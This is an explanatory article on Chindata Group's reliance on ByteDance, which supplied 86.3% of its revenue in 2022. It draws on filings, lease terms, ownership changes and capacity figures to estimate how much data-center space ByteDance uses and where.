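# Chindata Group's dependence on ByteDance as its dominant customer

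## Chindata, ByteDance and the leasing of data centers

Chindata Group builds very large data centers and leases them to internet companies. Most of its sites are in a wide belt around Beijing in northern China, and it also had sites elsewhere in Asia until its owners broke up the group. Its dominant tenant for years has been ByteDance, the Beijing company behind the short-video apps Douyin and TikTok, which supplied 68.2% of Chindata's revenue in 2019 and 86.3% in 2022. Investors use the term "customer concentration" for the degree to which a company's revenue comes from one or a few customers.

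Chindata's income depends on the plans of ByteDance, a company it does not control. ByteDance is private and does not publish annual accounts of the kind Chindata had to file while it was listed in the United States. Chindata's records are therefore among the few audited documents that help show how much computing ByteDance has built up, though interpreting them takes some knowledge of how the leases work.

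### From land to monthly bill

Colocation is the business of housing other companies' servers. A bank or a government office may rent a few racks in a retail data center, usually near a city center. In wholesale colocation, the landlord leases out whole halls or buildings, with power and cooling, and the customer fills them with its own machines. A hyperscale data center is a very large site for one or a few internet or cloud companies.

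The fullest recent description of how Chindata runs this business comes from one of its new owners, Guangdong HEC Technology (东阳光), a Shanghai-listed maker of electronic components, aluminum foil and chemicals. When HEC announced in September 2025 that it would buy into Chindata's Chinese operations, the Shanghai Stock Exchange sent it questions about the deal. *关于上海证券交易所对公司与关联方共同增资收购资产的监管工作函的回复公告* (2025), HEC's reply, covers contracts, fees, assets and customers. HEC was defending its purchase, so its descriptions of the business may be too favorable. The contract terms and figures are more reliable because the board is legally liable for their accuracy.

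A Chinese data center first needs a site, a grid connection and an official energy quota, all of which are affected by local policy. Companies do not always obtain them together. In 2025 Chindata had reserve land near Beijing for about 153 megawatts (MW) of new capacity, and energy quotas there for about 260 MW. Chindata prefers the outskirts of cities mostly because costs are lower. Drew Chen, a managing director at the private-equity firm Bain Capital, told the trade publication AVCJ in 2020 that Chindata built much larger sites a little outside the biggest cities, where the air is usually cooler and power bills are lower.

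The landlord then spends heavily, well before rent covers the outlay. According to Chindata's *Form 20-F* for 2020, the annual report that foreign companies listed in the United States file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the company put about 7.3 billion yuan into investments from 2018 to 2020, while its operations brought in under 0.7 billion yuan of cash. Shareholders and lenders supplied the difference. Interest expense rose from 24 million yuan in 2018 to 238 million in 2020, more than eight times that year's operating income.

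Chindata builds data centers to the customer's technical requirements, a practice the industry calls build-to-suit. Much of the money goes on electrical and cooling equipment. In May 2025 the Chinese business's machinery had a book value of 8.7 billion yuan, compared with 3.7 billion for buildings and 0.5 billion for land rights. Substations accounted for 1.1 billion yuan and diesel generators for another billion. The itemized list does not include servers, which belong to the tenant.

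Once a hall is ready, the customer installs its servers and decides what runs on them. The landlord keeps the power and cooling going around the clock and sends a bill every month. For the main customers, HEC Technology gives the fee as a simple product:

monthly fee = capacity delivered or actually used (in kilowatts) × contract price per kilowatt

Contracts run for 10 to 15 years, most for 10, at a stable price. Customers guarantee a minimum level of use and generally pay within 30 to 60 days of receiving an invoice. Chindata pays for electricity out of its fees. In 2024, three power suppliers charged its Chinese business a total of about 1.9 billion yuan, nearly a third of that business's revenue. New halls typically pass 90% occupancy within three to ten months of opening.

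Because of this division of labor, Chindata's records can show how many kilowatts of capacity ByteDance occupies, but not what its servers are doing. Chindata takes no part in producing or handling the data, and it records a megawatt of leased capacity the same way whether the servers are recommending videos or training a language model.

### Why the customers are few

Chindata leases data-center space wholesale, in units ranging from a single module to an entire campus. Very few companies need that much space at once. In China, the likely tenants are big internet companies, cloud providers and telecom carriers, and a handful of firms dominate each of those industries. A landlord that builds for them will almost inevitably have few customers.

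Other Chinese data center landlords also rely on a few customers for most of their revenue. At Range Intelligent Computing, the five largest customers supplied 99.7% of revenue in 2022 and 90.8% in 2024. At Shanghai AtHub, the share was close to 98% in both years. HEC Technology compared these figures with the 96% that Chindata's Chinese business drew from its top five customers in 2024, and concluded that Chindata did not differ materially from its peers.

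Wholesale leasing explains why Chindata has few customers, but it does not by itself explain why one of them, ByteDance, accounts for 86% of revenue. The top-five figure is the same whether five customers each pay a fifth of the revenue or one pays nearly all of it, but the landlord is far more exposed in the second case.

ByteDance leases an unusually large amount of data center space. Its main products, including Douyin and TikTok, need constant computation because servers choose which videos, articles and advertisements each user sees. This recommendation workload grows with the number of users and the time they spend. By 2020, AVCJ noted, ByteDance was also moving into cloud computing, in which a company sells computing to others. In May 2024 it launched Doubao, a large language model. According to public figures quoted by HEC Technology, Doubao processed more than 4 trillion tokens (small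 units of text) a day in December 2024 and more than 12 trillion a day in March 2025.

ByteDance regularly rents data centers. Besides its leases with Chindata in China, it was the anchor tenant, meaning the first and main one, in the opening phase of a hyperscale site in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Canada’s La Caisse in talks for stake* (2026). It leased that site from Bridge Data Centres, Chindata's former sister company. ByteDance was still a Chindata customer in China when Chindata's Chinese business came up for sale in 2025. HEC Technology identified the business's customers by number rather than by name, but a stockbroker's report on the deal, *点亮 AI 算力一体化平台之“光”* (2025), lists ByteDance among the customers that the buyer would gain.

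### What a megawatt figure counts

A data center's size is usually measured by its IT capacity, the electrical power in megawatts that it can deliver to servers. One megawatt feeds 50 racks that draw 20 kilowatts each. IT capacity excludes cooling and other overheads, which were modest at Chindata's Chinese sites in 2024. The sites drew 121 units of electricity for every 100 that the servers used.

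A single site can have several correct capacity figures at the same time. For example, a hypothetical campus has one finished building that can supply 20 MW and another under construction that will supply 10 MW. A tenant has signed for all of the first building and pays a reservation fee on 6 MW of the second. So far, the tenant's servers use 15 MW.

| Measure | What it counts | Invented campus |
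| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity in service | Finished capacity that is available for use | 20 MW |
| Total capacity | Capacity in service plus capacity under construction | 30 MW |
| Contracted capacity | Capacity for which a customer must pay service, rental or reservation fees | 26 MW |
| Utilized capacity | The part of capacity in service that customers are using | 15 MW |

Contracted capacity here exceeds capacity in service because reservation fees count before a building is finished. Utilized capacity, the smallest number in the table, comes closest to measuring running hardware. The 26 MW figure would badly mislead a reader about how much computing the tenant already had, but it might be the most useful figure for judging how much the tenant planned to have.

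The landlord can also bill for a minimum the tenant has guaranteed to use. If that minimum were 16 MW, the landlord could charge for 16 MW while the servers used 15 MW.

In its 2020 report, Chindata left its small retail data centers out of capacity in service. It also kept a separate category, "capacity with indication of interest," for space that a customer was seriously negotiating over but had not yet signed for. If the tenant in the example were in talks about the last 4 MW of the second building, those 4 MW would fall in this category and would not count as contracted.

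In May 2025 Chindata had 919 MW of capacity, with 782 MW in operation and 137 MW under construction. Customers had signed for, or awarded Chindata, only 44 MW of the capacity under construction. Build-to-suit therefore describes only part of how Chindata works. It also starts buildings before it has tenants for all the space, presumably because it expects to find them.

### Who has owned Chindata

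Bain Capital formed the group in 2019 by combining two businesses. One was the data-center division of Wangsu Science & Technology, a Chinese company that speeds up the delivery of web content. Bain bought a majority stake in the division that same year. The other was Bridge Data Centres, which Michael Foust and Kris Kumar had founded with Bain's backing to build data centers in Southeast Asia and India. The parent company was called BCPE Bridge Stack Limited until April 2020, when it became Chindata Group Holdings.

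By June 2020 the group had 196 MW across nine data centers, eight in China and one in Malaysia, and six more sites under construction. That September it listed on Nasdaq under the ticker CD, through American depositary shares (ADSs), US securities that each represented two ordinary shares. Bain remained in control. When Chindata filed for the listing, Bain held 57% of the company, the Dutch pension manager APG 10% and the South Korean conglomerate SK Group 9%, AVCJ reported.

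Chindata was publicly traded for a little over three years. On December 18, 2023, Bain and a group of existing and new investors completed a take-private, buying all the publicly held shares and ending the company's listing. Maples Group, whose lawyers advised Chindata, gives that date and confirms that the company left Nasdaq. Chindata then no longer had to publish accounts for American investors, so the detailed record of ByteDance's share of revenue stops at 2022.

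Bain then separated the Chinese and international businesses under a renamed parent, WinTriX. The Chinese business kept the Chindata name, so "Chindata" includes sites in Malaysia in a 2021 document but not in a 2026 one.

Bain has sold the Chinese business to a consortium led by Shenzhen Dongyangguang Industry, HEC Technology's parent company. Insurers and local government funds were among the other investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bain Sells Data Centers to HEC-Led Group in $4 Billion Deal* (2025). Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Pens Second Big AI Computing Services Deal* (2026) dates the purchase to September 2025, when the parties signed the agreement. Chinese competition authorities still had to review the deal, and The Straits Times dates its completion to January 2026.

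The buyers hold Chindata through a chain of holding companies with Yichang Dongshu No. 1 Investment at the top. HEC Technology, the listed company, owns 30% of Yichang Dongshu, and its parent and the outside investors own the rest. HEC Technology has proposed a second deal, in which it would issue new shares in exchange for the other 70%. 华尔街见闻's *东阳光：拟发行股份收购东数一号等公司股权，交易总价80.5亿元*, a bulletin from a Chinese financial news site, puts the number of sellers at 54. The Shanghai exchange suspended its review at the end of November 2026 because the audited accounts in the application had expired, according to 东阳光's *关于发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金暨关联交易事项的进展公告* (2026). HEC Technology is updating the accounts. The deal still needs the exchange's approval and then registration by China's securities regulator.

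The change of owner may reduce Chindata's dependence on ByteDance. China bars foreign investors from holding the license for running data centers, so under Bain the group held its licenses through Chinese companies that it controlled by contract. Chindata now has Chinese owners, and HEC Technology expects this to help it win government and financial customers, though in 2025 that was still only a plan.

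Bain kept Bridge and has been trying to sell at least 40% of it. By mid-November 2026 the Canadian pension fund La Caisse was the leading bidder, but the talks were neither exclusive nor final. Bridge operates in Malaysia, Thailand and India. It too is trying to rely less on its biggest tenants, and a person with knowledge of the sale told Reuters that it had signed new contracts with global technology companies.

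## What Chindata's filings show about revenue and contracts

While it was listed on Nasdaq, Chindata reported every year how much of its revenue came from ByteDance. The percentages for 2019 to 2021 are in its annual report for 2021, and the 2022 percentage is in its report for 2022. Chindata Group's *Form 6-K* (2023), which contains parts of a document for prospective bond buyers, also gives ByteDance's payments in yuan up to 2021. The 2022 payment in the table is 86.3% of total revenue.

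| Year | Total revenue (million yuan) | ByteDance's share | From ByteDance (million yuan) | From all other customers (million yuan) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 853.0 | 68.2% | 581.8 | 271.2 |
| 2020 | 1,831.1 | 81.7% | 1,495.6 | 335.5 |
| 2021 | 2,852.3 | 83.2% | 2,374.3 | 478.0 |
| 2022 | 4,551.7 | 86.3% | about 3,928 | about 624 |

ByteDance's payments to Chindata grew nearly sevenfold in three years. Revenue from other customers more than doubled over the same period, but ByteDance's share of the total still rose. In 2022, ByteDance's payments rose by about 65% and other revenue by about 30%. Other customers would have had to pay about 790 million yuan that year, some 170 million more than they did, to keep ByteDance's share at its 2021 level.

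Chindata's total revenue rose by 1,699 million yuan in 2022, and ByteDance accounted for about 1,554 million of that, or 91%. It had accounted for 93% of the growth in 2020 and 86% in 2021. ByteDance's share of total revenue kept rising because its share of each year's growth was higher than its share of the previous year's revenue.

The jump from 68.2% to 81.7% is harder to interpret than the later changes. Bain completed its purchase of the Chinese business on April 26, 2019, and the group's 2018 accounts include no revenue from colocation services in China. If the 2019 accounts also leave out the Chinese business's revenue from before the purchase, they understate ByteDance's share, because they include a full year of rent from Malaysia.

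ByteDance paid Chindata 661.5 million yuan in the first half of 2020, or 81.6% of Chindata's revenue, according to figures from its listing prospectus quoted by the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. That was more than ByteDance had paid in all of 2019. The 81.6% covers only those six months, though some press reports give it as a full-year figure.

The rise in ByteDance's share of Chindata's revenue may have paused in late 2022. The share was 86.6% in the first nine months of the year, and subtracting those months from the full year leaves a little under 86% for the fourth quarter. One quarter is weak evidence, and the nine-month accounts were unaudited.

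Chindata also changed its definition of ByteDance during these years. In its report for 2020, "ByteDance" meant a single company, Beijing ByteDance Internet Technology. From the 2021 report on, it meant two other companies and their affiliates. Chindata gave the same percentages for 2019 and 2020 under both definitions, so the change does not explain the rise.

These payments also show some of ByteDance's own spending, though only at one of its data center providers. They only roughly indicate how much computing it was doing, partly because they include electricity. Chindata sometimes includes power in its fees and sometimes bills for it separately, so a higher power price can raise revenue even if no servers are added. In the first nine months of 2022, revenue from colocation services, which includes most of ByteDance's payments, rose by 1,033 million yuan from a year earlier, while the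 utility costs of providing those services rose by 380 million yuan.

### The other customers

Revenue from customers other than ByteDance can be broken down most clearly for 2020, because all of Chindata's business with ByteDance was then in China. These other customers paid 335.5 million yuan that year. About 108 million came from Wangsu, the content-delivery company that had sold its data-center division to Bain, and another 125 million was rent from tenants in Malaysia. The rest paid only about 100 million yuan, less than 6% of Chindata's total revenue.

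Wangsu was the only other customer to reach 10% of revenue in any of the four years. Its payments rose from about 95 million yuan in 2019 to 108 million in 2020, but its share fell from 11.1% to 5.9% because Chindata's total revenue grew much faster.

Wangsu bought space from Chindata under three arrangements: it resold space in third-party data centers, resold space in Chindata's own data centers, and used some of Chindata's space itself. These contracts lasted two years and could be renewed only if both sides agreed. Some were due to expire in 2021, and Chindata warned that it might not renew them because it wanted to concentrate on hyperscale customers. It expected Wangsu's share to keep falling.

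Chindata regularly named Microsoft as a client in Malaysia but did not disclose how much Microsoft paid. The rental accounts give a rough upper limit, because all rent from Chindata's Malaysian hyperscale site made up 4.0% of revenue in 2021 and 3.1% in the first nine months of 2022. The figure was 15.1% in 2019, but at least two tenants must have shared the site, since no customer apart from ByteDance and Wangsu reached 10% of revenue that year. Microsoft was therefore a small customer by revenue, even though Chindata featured it prominently when describing its clients.

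The Malaysian rent did not cover its direct costs either. It came to 114.7 million yuan in 2021, against direct costs of 125.2 million, and had also fallen short in 2019 and 2020. Colocation services, by contrast, brought in 2,649 million yuan in 2021 against direct costs of 1,447 million, and produced essentially all of Chindata's gross profit (revenue minus direct costs). The group went from a net loss of 283 million yuan in 2020 to a net profit of 316 million in 2021.

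ByteDance's share of gross profit was probably higher than its 83.2% share of revenue. If ByteDance paid only for colocation services, and Chindata earned its average colocation margin on those payments, ByteDance supplied about 90% of gross profit in 2021. ByteDance may well have used its size to negotiate lower prices, which would reduce that share.

Some of the growth in revenue from other customers may not have been rent. Chindata's income from construction and miscellaneous services rose from 4 million yuan in 2020 to 88 million in 2021, mainly because it was constructing buildings for a client's data centers. Chindata did not name the client. If it was not ByteDance, the increase accounts for more than half of the 2021 growth in revenue from other customers. Construction income is less dependable than rent because it stops when the building is finished.

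Chindata was becoming more specialized in hyperscale data centers, the kind ByteDance leased, as its smaller sites became less important. In mid-2020 it offered colocation at 45 retail data centers, where customers could typically leave or cut their space with a month's notice. It also had two wholesale sites that it did not class as hyperscale. Together, the retail and wholesale sites supplied 21.1% of revenue in 2019 and 5.3% in 2021. Their share fell partly because hyperscale grew faster and partly because their own revenue dropped, from about 244 million yuan in 2020 to 151 million in 2021.

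### Customer figures after 2022

The audited figures in Chindata's American filings end in 2022, before ByteDance launched its Doubao language model. HEC Technology's 2024 figure for the top five customers covers only the Chinese business and does not separate out the largest customer, so it does not show whether Chindata's dependence has risen or fallen since the group left Nasdaq.

### What ByteDance agreed to

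When Chindata listed, its agreements with ByteDance covered only that company's operations in China, where it runs Douyin. Press reports that name TikTok as the customer are wrong about those contracts. By the time of its annual report for 2022, Chindata also had agreements with ByteDance in Malaysia, but it did not specify which ByteDance products used the space there.

The Chinese agreements are build-to-suit, and Chindata also provides the technical services to run the data centers. In the prospectus and the filings up to February 2023, the service fees ByteDance pays include "cabinet fees" and "cabinet vacancy fees" (a cabinet is a rack that holds servers). Chindata did not publish the rates or explain the vacancy fee, which is presumably a charge for racks that ByteDance has reserved but left empty. That would fit HEC Technology's later description of customers guaranteeing a minimum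 level of use. Because the other fees vary mainly with use, a ten-year contract does not fix how much ByteDance will pay each year.

Chindata has also reserved extra capacity for some unnamed hyperscale customers and given them the right of first refusal over it. If ByteDance is one of them, this would help explain how its share kept growing, because it could claim neighboring space before Chindata offered it to anyone else.

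ByteDance's contracts typically last ten years, at the long end of the five to ten years that Chindata gives for hyperscale customers generally. The expiry dates moved as ByteDance signed new ones:

| Document | When the current ByteDance contracts expire |
| --- | --- |
| Prospectus, 2020 | 2027 to 2030 |
| Annual report for 2020 | 2027 to 2030 |
| Annual report for 2021 | 2027 to 2030 |
| Bond document, February 2023 | 2027 to 2032 |
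| Annual report for 2022 | 2027 to 2033 |

The last date did not move in the report for 2021, even though Chindata opened several large buildings that year. Customers had already signed for most of that space by the end of 2020, so the dates make sense if a ten-year term starts when the customer signs. Chindata may also have carried the wording over from the previous report.

The first of these contracts expire in 2027, under Chindata's new owners, unless the parties have changed them since. Chindata's summary of the terms gave the range of expiry dates but not how much business ends each year. The earliest expiries probably affect a fairly small part of the business. ByteDance paid Chindata only 15% as much in 2019 as in 2022, which suggests that most of the business rests on contracts signed later.

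Agreements in China generally renew automatically unless one side gives written notice "within 30 days before the expiration." This gives Chindata limited protection because the two companies still have to negotiate the length of the renewal, so ByteDance is not committed to another ten years or any other set period. Read literally, the clause also lets ByteDance give notice in the final month. Since even new halls take months to fill, Chindata could be left with empty space for some time. For Malaysia, Chindata reported only that the agreements generally renew automatically.

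ByteDance may also be able to leave before a contract ends. Chindata's summary of the ByteDance terms does not include an early exit right, but the company reported that its contracts with significant customers typically contain one. A customer can leave if Chindata fails to deliver the agreed services, and in some cases without giving a reason, as long as it gives enough notice and pays a fee. The fee is a substantial part of the total service fees and depends on how much of the term has passed. It is usually less than the revenue Chindata would have received by keeping the customer.

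Suppose a tenant paying 100 million yuan a year leaves three years early. Chindata would lose 300 million yuan of expected revenue and would usually receive less than that in compensation. But it would no longer have to pay to power the tenant's servers, and utilities cost about 31% of colocation-services revenue in the first nine months of 2022. Compensation well below 300 million yuan could therefore still make up for the lost profit, especially if Chindata found a new tenant quickly. Without the fee schedule, it is impossible to tell how much of the lost profit the compensation would cover.

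In the February 2023 bond document, Chindata Group described its hyperscale customers as making "irrevocable commitments on price and contract term." That is hard to reconcile with the exit rights in its annual reports. The annual reports are more reliable on this point because the exit rights appear in warnings to shareholders, where Chindata had less reason to present itself favorably than in the list of company strengths that contains the quoted phrase. As of the 2022 annual report, issued in 2023, neither Chindata nor ByteDance had ended any of their contracts early.

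## What capacity records show about ByteDance's computing

Chindata had 196 MW of capacity in service in June 2020 and 613 MW at the end of 2022, about three times as much. The 871 MW total it reported for the end of 2022 is not comparable with the 2020 figure because it includes 257 MW still under construction.

Most of the growth came after Chindata listed on Nasdaq. The company had 193 MW in service at the end of 2019, almost the same amount in mid-2020, and 291 MW at the end of 2020. Later figures are in the table.

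| Date | In service (MW) | Total (MW) | "Committed" (MW) | Utilized (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2021 | 440 | 673 | 589 | 304 |
| September 2022 | 579 | 821 | 700 | 454 |
| End of 2022 | 613 | 871 | 800 | 525 |
| March 2023 | 639 | 898 | 816 | 537 |

Chindata's utilized capacity rose by 73% in 2022, while its capacity in service rose by 39%, because customers were filling halls that Chindata had finished earlier. One 30 MW building near Beijing, which opened in the third quarter of 2022, went from 1 MW in use that September to 28 MW in December.

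Nearly a quarter of the 800 MW in the "committed" column was not yet under contract. The data centers listed in Chindata's annual report for 2022 add up to 612 MW of contracted capacity and 189 MW with only an "indication of interest." ByteDance's newest demand was part of the uncontracted capacity. In its results for the fourth quarter of 2022, Chindata Group (2023) attributed 92 MW of that quarter's 100 MW of new commitments to its "anchor client," and all 92 MW were indications of interest. Chindata did not name the client, but only ByteDance fits the description.

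These indications tended to become contracts. In the first quarter of 2023, customers signed for 69 MW in Malaysia that had previously counted only as interest. At one Malaysian building, a customer was already using all 19 MW at the end of 2022, before any of it counted as contracted.

### How much of it ByteDance used

Chindata did not publish ByteDance's capacity, but its revenue share allows a rough estimate. ByteDance supplied 86.3% of revenue in 2022, and customers were using 537 MW in March 2023:

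0.863 × 537 MW ≈ 463 MW

The main assumption is that ByteDance paid the same per megawatt as other customers. A different price would change the result only slightly, because ByteDance was such a large part of the total. It would have been using about 476 MW if it paid 20% less per megawatt than other customers, and about 451 MW if it paid 20% more.

Chindata's revenue per megawatt seems to have been similar in Malaysia and China. Rent from its first Malaysian site made up 3.1% of the group's revenue in the first nine months of 2022. The site's tenants were using 12 MW that September, and if they used about the same amount all year, this was between 2.6% and 3.9% of the group's utilized capacity over the period. Prices could still have differed between customers within China, where nearly all of ByteDance's servers were.

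Some revenue, such as that from retail data centers and construction, did not come from the capacity in the table. If such sources made up 3% of 2022 revenue, and none of that came from ByteDance, the estimate rises to about 478 MW. The dates also differ, since the revenue share covers all of 2022 and the capacity figure is for March 2023. Other customers began using more space in India and Malaysia late in 2022, too late to add much to that year's revenue, so the estimate may be a few megawatts too high.

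Chindata's regional capacity figures put an upper limit on how much ByteDance used. Chindata Group (2023) reported utilized capacity of 488 MW in China and 49 MW in Malaysia and India for the first quarter of 2023. ByteDance had agreements in China and Malaysia, but Chindata reported none in India. ByteDance's Malaysian space was probably the 19 MW building mentioned above, in Johor, the state next to Singapore. If so, ByteDance used at most 507 MW, which assumes it used all the occupied capacity in China.

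Without the Johor building, the 463 MW estimate leaves about 444 MW in China, or 91% of what all customers were using there. The other customers would have had 44 MW between them, which is plausible because they included at least one Chinese cloud company and an international client with space near Beijing. A range of 450 to 480 MW seems reasonable for ByteDance's total. This is the capacity its equipment occupied, and the electricity it drew at any moment could have been lower.

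The same method gives about 253 MW for the end of 2021, using that year's revenue share. ByteDance therefore added roughly 200 MW at this one landlord in 2022.

### Where the servers were

Nearly all of ByteDance's space was in what Chindata calls the Greater Beijing Area, which extends beyond the city into Hebei and Shanxi provinces. Customers used only 13 MW at Chindata's other Chinese sites in March 2023, so at least 430 MW of the estimated total must have been in Greater Beijing.

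Most of the capacity there was in two cities. At the end of 2022, Chindata had 324 MW, finished or under construction, in Zhangjiakou, in Hebei northwest of Beijing, and 308 MW in Datong, farther west in Shanxi. It said it could build more in both cities for customers, "in particular our anchor customer."

The evidence for Datong is more direct. Chindata Group placed some of ByteDance's new demand in two buildings on its Shanxi campus, in Lingqiu county. In February 2023 it finished a substation there that could support up to 360 MW of servers, more than Chindata's entire capacity in the province at the time. Bianews's *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (2026), a Chinese summary of foreign press reports, also names ByteDance as a customer at a Chindata campus near Datong.

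ByteDance's minimum use of Zhangjiakou can be estimated from Chindata's capacity elsewhere. About 99 MW of the Datong capacity was unfinished, which left at most 209 MW for customers to use. Chindata had only another 37 MW in Greater Beijing outside the two cities. To reach its estimated total, ByteDance would have had to be using at least about 180 MW in Zhangjiakou. It was not the only customer there, as Chindata opened a 26 MW building in the city for an international client in early 2023.

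The Johor campus was much smaller but growing fast. Chindata planned three phases there, totaling 104 MW, and finished the first in about 11 months. The demand for the 43 MW third phase came from ByteDance. In the second quarter of 2023, ByteDance asked for another 22 MW overseas, according to a Chindata release carried by GuruFocus, a financial data site.

### What the servers were doing

A megawatt figure gives the amount of power available to the servers but not their number or type. An ordinary server might draw half a kilowatt, and a graphics processor (GPU) for AI might draw 1 to 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the machine. At those rates, ByteDance's 463 MW could run more than 900,000 ordinary servers, between 300,000 and 460,000 GPUs, or a mix of the two.

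Capacity records also don't show how the power is divided between uses. ByteDance runs its recommendation workload, stores videos, converts them into formats that suit different phones and connections, and trains AI models. A tenant can also replace ordinary servers with GPUs without changing the capacity it leases, so its use of that capacity could change greatly while the recorded figure stays flat.

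By September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, customers had contracted for 555 MW in Chindata's finished buildings, most of which had opened in 2021 or earlier. Demand for chatbots can hardly explain leases that ByteDance signed years before it released its own chatbot, Doubao.

A 2022 paper by ByteDance engineers gives some idea of what the company was running instead. It describes Monolith, a recommendation system that learns from what users do and updates itself while they are using the app. Such a system keeps a separate list of numbers for each user and each item it might recommend, which takes a great deal of memory and constant computation when the audience is very large. The paper is good evidence that recommendation took substantial computing at ByteDance, but it does not show that the system ran in a Chindata building.

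A later paper, published in 2024 by ByteDance engineers and academic colleagues, describes MegaScale, a system for training large language models on more than 10,000 GPUs. The work began before publication, so ByteDance may have been training language models while Chindata was still reporting its capacity. This paper does not connect its GPUs to Chindata either. Even if the whole cluster had been in Zhangjiakou, it would have accounted for little of the demand. On the assumptions above, 10,000 GPUs would need 10 to 15 MW, or 2% to 3% of what ByteDance was using at Chindata.

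Chindata's own comments on AI also support this. In the first quarter of 2023, ByteDance contracted for about 2 MW of extra space in existing buildings in northern China, partly for high-density cabinets, which are racks that supply much more power than usual, as GPU servers often require. Huapeng Wu, Chindata's chief executive, linked such cabinets to AI-generated content and said an existing client had recently been adding the technology to its products. He expected the technology to increase demand "in the long term."

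The usual inference, that ByteDance's early demand came mainly from video, recommendation and advertising, is probably right. There is no public breakdown of the servers' work, so the inference rests on timing and the nature of ByteDance's business. That demand would still have included AI, because recommendation is a form of machine learning. The inference applies only up to early 2023. Chindata's Chinese sites grew from 539 MW in service at the end of 2022 to 782 MW in May 2025, according to later figures from HEC Technology, and language models could account for a much larger share of that growth than of the earlier demand.

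### ByteDance's total in 2026

The broadest recent estimate of ByteDance's capacity comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and data centers. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) put the capacity of China's data centers at more than 24 gigawatts (GW), or 24,000 MW. They estimated that ByteDance occupies roughly a fifth of this, which would be about 4.8 GW, and rents nearly all of its space.

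SemiAnalysis builds the estimate from individual sites. It tracks more than 1,000 facilities belonging to over 60 operators, records when each one adds capacity, and tries to identify the tenants of each building. For leading operators, it also uses their customer mix to divide up capacity. The 463 MW figure for Chindata relies on a similar step, so both can be wrong for the same reasons, for instance if a large tenant pays less than others.

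Tenants are hard to identify in China because some landlords have never listed on a stock exchange and a company may rent through a middleman. Chindata signed some contracts with intermediaries instead of the companies whose servers it housed. China's total capacity is also uncertain. Everlyn and colleagues noted that published estimates differ by a factor of 15, no doubt partly because people count different things. SemiAnalysis sells its building-level data, which makes its estimate hard for outsiders to check. Press reports that repeat the one-fifth figure, including the Bianews summary, do not independently confirm it.

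The estimate also counts delivered capacity, meaning space that landlords have finished and handed over. ByteDance may not yet have filled all of it with servers. According to Chindata's records, its customers were using only 69% of the capacity in service at the end of 2021.

Still, the estimate would have to be badly wrong to change the comparison with Chindata. ByteDance's roughly 444 MW at Chindata's Chinese sites in March 2023 equals about 9% of 4.8 GW. Chindata's share of ByteDance's capacity was probably higher at the time, because the two figures are more than three years apart and ByteDance was surely much smaller in 2023. But even the total capacity that Chindata's Chinese business had in operation in May 2025, not all of which ByteDance used, equals only 16% of SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2026.

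Chindata therefore depends on ByteDance far more than ByteDance depends on Chindata. ByteDance supplied 86% of Chindata's revenue in 2022, while Chindata probably houses between a tenth and a sixth of ByteDance's capacity in China today. ByteDance could not easily move hundreds of megawatts of running servers, but it has many other places to put new ones.

### Other landlords

ByteDance reportedly signed a 500 MW lease in 2026 with VNET, a Chinese landlord listed in the United States. That is more than the capacity ByteDance was estimated to be using across all of Chindata's buildings in March 2023.

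VNET and its larger rival GDS, the two Chinese data center landlords with American listings, signed 1.3 GW of wholesale orders in the first half of 2026. Yet Everlyn and colleagues estimate that the pair won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and the e-commerce company Alibaba placed between 2024 and September 2026. The rest went to landlords that American investors rarely follow, a group that has included Chindata since it left Nasdaq.

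ByteDance may soon rent far more capacity. According to Bianews, the South China Morning Post reported in September 2026 that ByteDance was talking to data center providers about adding 5 to 6 GW in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. This would more than double its capacity in China, as estimated by SemiAnalysis. The companies were still in talks, and projects of this size usually open in stages over several years, so the figure should not be counted as existing capacity.

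Outside China, ByteDance is still the main tenant of Bridge Data Centres in Johor, but Chindata has not received that rent since the group broke up. ByteDance also works with DayOne, a Singapore company, and leases space in Norway from Green Mountain. TikTok's American service runs in Oracle's data centers in Texas.

ByteDance's largest project in Latin America is a 300 MW data center under construction at the port of Pecém in northeastern Brazil. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, describes plans for a larger second phase. ByteDance was looking for developers to build it.

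SemiAnalysis expects the combined overseas leasing of China's big internet and cloud companies to double between 2026 and 2029, to almost 4 GW. That figure excludes the hundreds of thousands of GPUs they rent from Western cloud companies. A cloud customer does not need a data center lease, so any count of the buildings ByteDance occupies will miss part of its computing.

### Building for itself

ByteDance has also begun to develop its own data centers in mainland China. In a notice reported by 华尔街见闻, it invited contractors to apply to test these "self-built" data centers before they open. The work covers cooling, power and other systems in buildings of 22 to 60 MW each. These are similar in size to many of Chindata's, the largest of which had 71 MW at the end of 2022. ByteDance did not disclose how many buildings it was planning, and contractors were to learn the start dates later.

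One of ByteDance's projects is close to a Chindata campus. Bianews reports that ByteDance is investing $614 million in an AI data center in Guangling, which, like Lingqiu, is a county in Datong. In July 2026, ByteDance set up subsidiaries in Ulanqab and in Zhongwei, a city in the northwestern region of Ningxia, each with a little over 200 million yuan of capital. iNews24's *'데이터센터 확장' 노리는 中 빅테크, 기대·우려 시선 공존* (2026), a Korean report based on Yicai's coverage, lists their registered business as leasing non-residential property. That could mean ByteDance intends to own buildings there, but a registration is weak evidence of construction.

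A shortage of money is unlikely to hold ByteDance back. Dina (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* that banks had offered the company more than it asked for, although the parties had not yet signed the loan. ByteDance was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion a year on AI infrastructure. By comparison, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

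Buildings would account for only a small part of such a budget. Chindata put its construction cost at about $3.3 million per megawatt in 2022. At that price, $70 billion would pay for some 21 GW of data centers, nearly as much as SemiAnalysis counts in all of China. Most of the money must therefore be for chips and servers. American export controls restrict ByteDance's access to Nvidia's most advanced chips, and landlords cannot remove that limit. Building a gigawatt of its own data centers would cost ByteDance roughly $3.3 billion at Chindata's 2022 price, less than 5% of one year's spending at the top of the range. If ByteDance keeps renting from companies like Chindata, it will probably be because they already have the land, grid connections and energy quotas, or can build faster.

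## How the company, investors and lenders judged the risk

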